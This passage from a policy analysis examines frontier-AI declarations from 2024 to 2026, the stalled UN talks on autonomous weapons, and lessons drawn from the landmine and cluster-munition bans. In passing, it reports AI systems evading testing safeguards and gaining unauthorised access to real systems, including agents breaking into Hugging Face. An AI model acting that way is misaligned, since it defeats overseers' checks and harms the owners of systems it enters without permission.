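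However, China's support has not extended to accepting limits on its own developers. It was not among the first signatories of either autumn declaration, and neither the UN bodies nor the organisation China has proposed would give foreign inspectors access to a Chinese data centre.

| Text | Governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 21 signatories (including the EU), two ratifications | Signed, not ratified | Not eligible to sign |
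| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 to 61 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 to 88 | Signed | Signed |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | 35 | Led it | Did not sign |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six at launch | Attended, did not sign | Did not sign |

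China could join the Council of Europe's convention only after it takes effect, and only if every existing member agreed to invite it.

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September. The main AI result that month was a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. The hotline does not restrict what either country builds, and it depends on each side being willing to admit to an accident.

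### Why other governments hesitate

Some governments outside the two leading countries fear being left behind more than losing control of AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their leaders' statements from September. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents.

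Pakistan took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." If development stopped today, the countries with the best models would keep them, and everyone else would have to pay for access. The Finnish-Norwegian call seems to anticipate this objection. It says governments must strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. That wording may have made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

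Other leaders wanted to go further. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Türkiye, asked for a UN convention on AI the day after his foreign minister had signed the much weaker call. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a few technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel.

### Did petitions or incidents move the signatories?

The leaders' September text borrowed wording from the AI company employees' July statement but left out its request for tools to slow AI down. Compared with other calls, the leaders' text also favored testing and disclosure over limits.

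| Earlier demand | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by outsiders (pause letter, 2023) | Independent evaluation | Evaluation by qualified independent experts |
| Liability for harm (pause letter, 2023) | Nothing | Governments to clarify liability for large-scale damage |
| Safe ways to report risks (staff letter, 2024) | Nothing | Confidential channels for whistleblowers |
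| Enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Unspecified thresholds at which states would meet | Nothing |
| Prohibition on superintelligence (2025) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Off-switches (Pro-Human declaration, 2026) | AI must remain under human control | Shutdown mechanisms |

These matches are in substance, not wording, so they are weak evidence that any particular call had an effect. For example, the 2024 Seoul commitments already included outside evaluation, and the Paris Call cites those commitments.

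The signatories explain their decision mainly by citing recent incidents and warnings from AI insiders. The Finnish-Norwegian call mentions AI systems that have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and says that "leading scientists and executives" are warning about the speed of development. It does not mention a petition or a campaign group. At Bridgetown, Guterres similarly cited recent cyberattacks and outages, along with warnings from leading AI developers.

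The red lines campaign launched during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, but serving leaders did not respond with a joint text on controlling frontier AI. They issued one at the next year's high-level week, in September 2026. By then, models had improved, company staff and executives had spoken out, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes, but it suggests that the earlier petition was not enough by itself.

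Pressure on parliaments does not predict the signatures well either. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked their prime minister for a ban on superintelligence ten days before the Finnish-Norwegian call, but Britain was not among its first signatories. Canada was among them, and ControlAI had also briefed many lawmakers there. Britain later supported the Paris Call, but it may not have changed its position. Britain said in 2025 that the earlier Paris text neglected national security, and the Paris Call dealt with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

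The declarations' influence on each other is easier to trace. Gill said the Bridgetown summit built on the momentum of the September and November calls. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian call. Ranne had an interest in saying so, but Gill represents the host and did not need to credit either call.

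### Are soft agreements worth having?

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September speeches and declarations but wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to keep companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements out of their markets. Four days later, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the Finnish-Norwegian call by asking governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

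Aguirre's demands expose a weakness in the declarations, because governments could carry out most of the demands at home without waiting for the United States or China. The EU and Canada can refuse to let an American company sell a model to their citizens, even though they cannot stop the company from training it. Their own businesses would then lose access to products they use, and none of the declarations commits a government to accepting that loss.

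Supporters of non-binding agreements reply that binding ones usually grow out of them. Stuart Russell, who wants much stricter rules, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to develop binding ones. The Council of Europe's convention offers a small example. Its definition of an AI system matches, almost word for word, one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2023 in a non-binding recommendation, so treaty negotiators did not have to spend months arguing over the term.

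Non-binding agreements are also faster. The convention took five years to negotiate and draft, and is still not in force two years after it opened for signature. The number of governments supporting the Paris Call nearly tripled in 11 days. Companies can sign a declaration too, whereas a treaty applies to them only through national laws.

Governments can sign declarations quickly because they promise so little in them. The New Delhi declaration has the most signatures and the weakest provisions on safety. The convention has only two ratifications, though it also had a smaller pool of countries to draw on.

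After making voluntary commitments in Seoul, most companies published the safety frameworks they had promised, but several leading ones weakened their promises to stop. Companies have been more willing to keep promises to test and disclose, which make up most of the Paris Call, so those parts seem more likely to work. Governments and companies could show progress by opening the public repository of test results before the next global AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

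## What does the long campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons show?

The declarations on frontier AI are too recent to show whether non-binding texts lead to binding ones. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons is a longer test, since it has run since 2013. In October 2026, 163 governments voted for negotiations on rules for these weapons. A conference in Geneva could have opened those negotiations in November, but Russia refused and the United States also resisted. Governments instead agreed to spend two more years working on a text that may never become binding.

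### What campaigners want to ban

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, nobody has to approve its strikes. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source. Its operator may not know which radar it will hit, or when. A drone whose pilot chooses the target over a video link is not autonomous, however advanced it is. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, though some autonomous weapons use no AI.

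The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Critics doubt that a machine can make those judgements. They also ask who would be responsible if it killed the wrong person.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control. It would allow other autonomous weapons with restrictions, such as limits on where and for how long they operate. Under these rules, a Harpy might remain legal because it attacks equipment, but a drone that hunted soldiers by their body heat would be illegal even if it never hit a civilian.

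Many governments also favour banning some systems and regulating the rest, but their ban is often narrower. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for prohibiting weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war. Using such a weapon is already illegal, so this ban would add much less than campaigners want.

### The campaign and the 2015 letter

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held their first meeting on them in May 2014. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The campaign probably helped get the talks started, although a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, had also called for a moratorium in spring 2013.

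The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the AI researchers' open letter in July 2015. The signatories, who included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They warned that such weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, would need no rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them and terrorists would soon buy them on the black market. The letter showed diplomats that many people who built AI supported a ban, though it cannot have started the Geneva talks, which had begun 14 months earlier.

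Campaigners' influence is clearest in the vocabulary of the talks. A British campaign group, Article 36, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and several governments later used it in their own proposals. By 2025 most countries in the CCW's expert group had accepted a softer version, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The United States still denied that existing law requires such control.

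The expert group has led the work since 2017. By 2019 it had agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Its members then spent years on definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most others feared that it would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Others, including Britain and New Zealand, thought that "identify" could narrow the work too much. Bruun and colleagues trace these disputes to governments wanting to keep particular weapons outside any future rules.

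The CCW's 2021 review conference also failed to agree on rules. Newstes.ru, a Russian news site citing Reuters, reported that Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted a treaty was needed.

### Four years of votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, although these cannot force any country to negotiate. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt told the Arms Control Association that the Assembly gave countries another way to say what they thought should happen.

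| Vote | For | Against | Governments opposed | What the resolution requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | 152 | 4 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by the UN secretary-general |
| Dec 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| Dec 2025 | 164 | 6 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the expert group's text, "with a view to future negotiations" |
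| Oct 2026, in committee | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations on an instrument |

The names of the opponents come from Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023), Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Bruun and colleagues, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

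The October 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, where UN members vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, so it is fairer to compare it with earlier committee votes. In those, 164 countries voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 156 in 2025. Support therefore recovered in 2026 even though the resolution asked for more.

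These totals still overstate support for a binding treaty. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution, but only after it had opposed any mandate for treaty negotiations and the sponsors had left one out. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few heavily armed countries had cut down the text. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution, a shift that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration. China abstained in both years.

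At the Geneva conference in November 2026, more than 100 countries called for new law, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Iran were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

### How one country can block a mandate

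The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. By objecting, Russia could stop the other 127 from negotiating a new protocol within the CCW. It did not need this power to protect its own weapons, because a protocol would bind only the countries that accepted it.

The best argument for requiring consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. A treaty without them would leave out many of the countries that develop autonomous weapons. But consensus also means that any agreement has to be acceptable to the least willing member.

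In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text, which the Dutch foreign minister called an important step (*The Express Tribune's UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). However, the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the draft and had removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

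The review conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the mandate over the following days.

| Stage | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
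| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but what the conference's president said is consistent with Løvold's account. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the president as saying that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a compromise. The Americans still opposed a binding commitment. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected a US proposal to allow the process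 five years and said governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

The expert group now has until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty remained possible. But Russia or the United States could block it again. In 2023, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument" (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated his call for negotiations three days after the conference ended.

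### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners have got around the consensus rule before. The CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines in May 1996 but would not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of the following year. They agreed on the text in September 1997.

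Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave some unexploded. After a CCW conference failed to open negotiations on them in November 2006, Norway started separate talks in February 2007. The governments in those talks adopted a ban 15 months later, in May 2008.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
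| Campaign coalition formed | 1992 | 2003 | 2013 |
| Willing countries began separate talks | October 1996 | February 2007 | Not by early December 2026 |
| Treaty text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 | None |
| Treaty took effect | March 1999 | August 2010 | None |
| Major countries that stayed out | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Not applicable |

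The mine ban changed behaviour even in some countries that did not join. The number of countries making anti-personnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and legal trade in them almost stopped. By 2022 the United States had used only one such mine since the 1991 Gulf War. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Some of this might have happened without the treaty, since armies were already finding other ways to defend ground, but few governments would have destroyed their whole stockpiles for that reason alone.

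The war in Ukraine weakened the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, which lasted longest where governments did not expect to need the weapons. Russia has used both weapons extensively there. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, then left the mine treaty.

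A separate treaty on autonomous weapons is still possible. In 2021 a member of Stop Killer Robots expected a country such as Austria or New Zealand to begin talks outside the UN, but five years later none had. Bruun and colleagues found that most governments still considered the CCW the best forum for the subject and were waiting for the 2026 conference. The outcome of that conference gives them less reason to wait.

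Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face a harder problem than those who drafted the mine ban, because inspectors can recognise and count mines. An autonomous drone may look identical to one with a human pilot, and a software update could make a piloted drone autonomous. The humanitarian case is also less familiar to the public. By the 1990s, mines had killed or maimed civilians for decades, whereas campaigners want to restrict autonomous weapons before their use becomes common.

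Countries can agree by consensus to ban a weapon before any army has used it widely, as the CCW's members did in 1995 when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. But few generals thought such lasers would decide a war, while many expect autonomous drones to do so.

### Did the 2018 pledge restrain companies?

Google DeepMind was the best-known company to sign FLI's 2018 pledge not to help make or use lethal autonomous weapons. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, also signed.

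The pledge probably changed little at Clearpath or DeepMind. In 2014, Clearpath had publicly promised not to build killer robots. When Google bought DeepMind that year, DeepMind's founders obtained an assurance against military use of their technology, as TIME later reported. Google adopted a policy against AI for weapons a month before the pledge, after staff protested over Project Maven. Most of the companies that signed already did not want to make such weapons, and the large arms manufacturers did not sign.

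Google's 2018 policy was broader than the pledge. It ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and technology whose main purpose was to injure people, whether or not a human chose the target. Google removed both exclusions in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague explained in a blog post that global competition for AI leadership had grown and that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. That July, Google was one of four AI companies to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

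Removing the policy did not by itself break DeepMind's pledge, because Google could supply an army with planning or analysis software without helping to build an autonomous weapon. But the company gave up its own rule, which was clearer and broader than the pledge. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance with the pledge, since much military work is secret and a general-purpose model can be used in many systems.

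Other companies and signatories have moved closer to military work. OpenAI, which had not signed the pledge, dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 and agreed that December to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. Musk signed both the 2015 letter and the pledge as an individual. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that his companies SpaceX and xAI had entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Entering the contest fits poorly with the intent of the pledge, but it does not prove that he broke his promise, because a person might still choose the targets.

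In early 2026, Anthropic kept to a similar limit by refusing to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon penalised it by labelling it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep its products out of defence work. Anthropic had not signed the pledge, which came three years before the company was founded. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected because current models were too unreliable for such weapons. He did not argue that the weapons were always wrong, so the company could change its position as models improve.

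### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Support from more governments may not be enough to secure limits on frontier AI. In October, 163 countries voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons. That is more than four-fifths of UN members, far above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to start spreading by itself. But voting for a resolution is a weak form of support, and the countries that mattered most for autonomous weapons did not change their positions.

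The choice of forum also matters. If governments negotiate a frontier AI treaty by consensus, the United States and China can each weaken the text before deciding whether to sign it. Supporters would then have to decide whether to wait for consensus or leave the forum, as supporters of a landmine ban did.

A treaty without the major powers would achieve less for frontier AI than it did for mines. Scores of armies had mines, so each government that gave them up reduced the world's supply, even if the United States and Russia kept theirs. The most capable AI models come from a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, and a treaty among other countries would not stop those companies from training more. Such a treaty might have more influence if the Netherlands joined, because it could restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

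A treaty on frontier AI would also have the advantage of covering only a small number of developers. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier training, and inspectors could look for very large data centres. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to deal with dozens of armies and with armed groups that can assemble drones from cheap parts.

Civilian use makes frontier AI harder to ban than mines were. Companies, hospitals and researchers depend on general-purpose models, while few businesses lost anything when governments prohibited mines. Civilian use also makes frontier AI easier to regulate, because a government can keep an unsafe product off its own market but has no similar power over a foreign army's weapons.

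Governments have protected their military freedom even in agreements on civilian AI. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, and the UN's scientific panel deals only with non-military AI. The same exemption might persuade the United States and China to accept limits on frontier models. It would also leave a large gap, because an army could train or use a model that a company could not legally sell.
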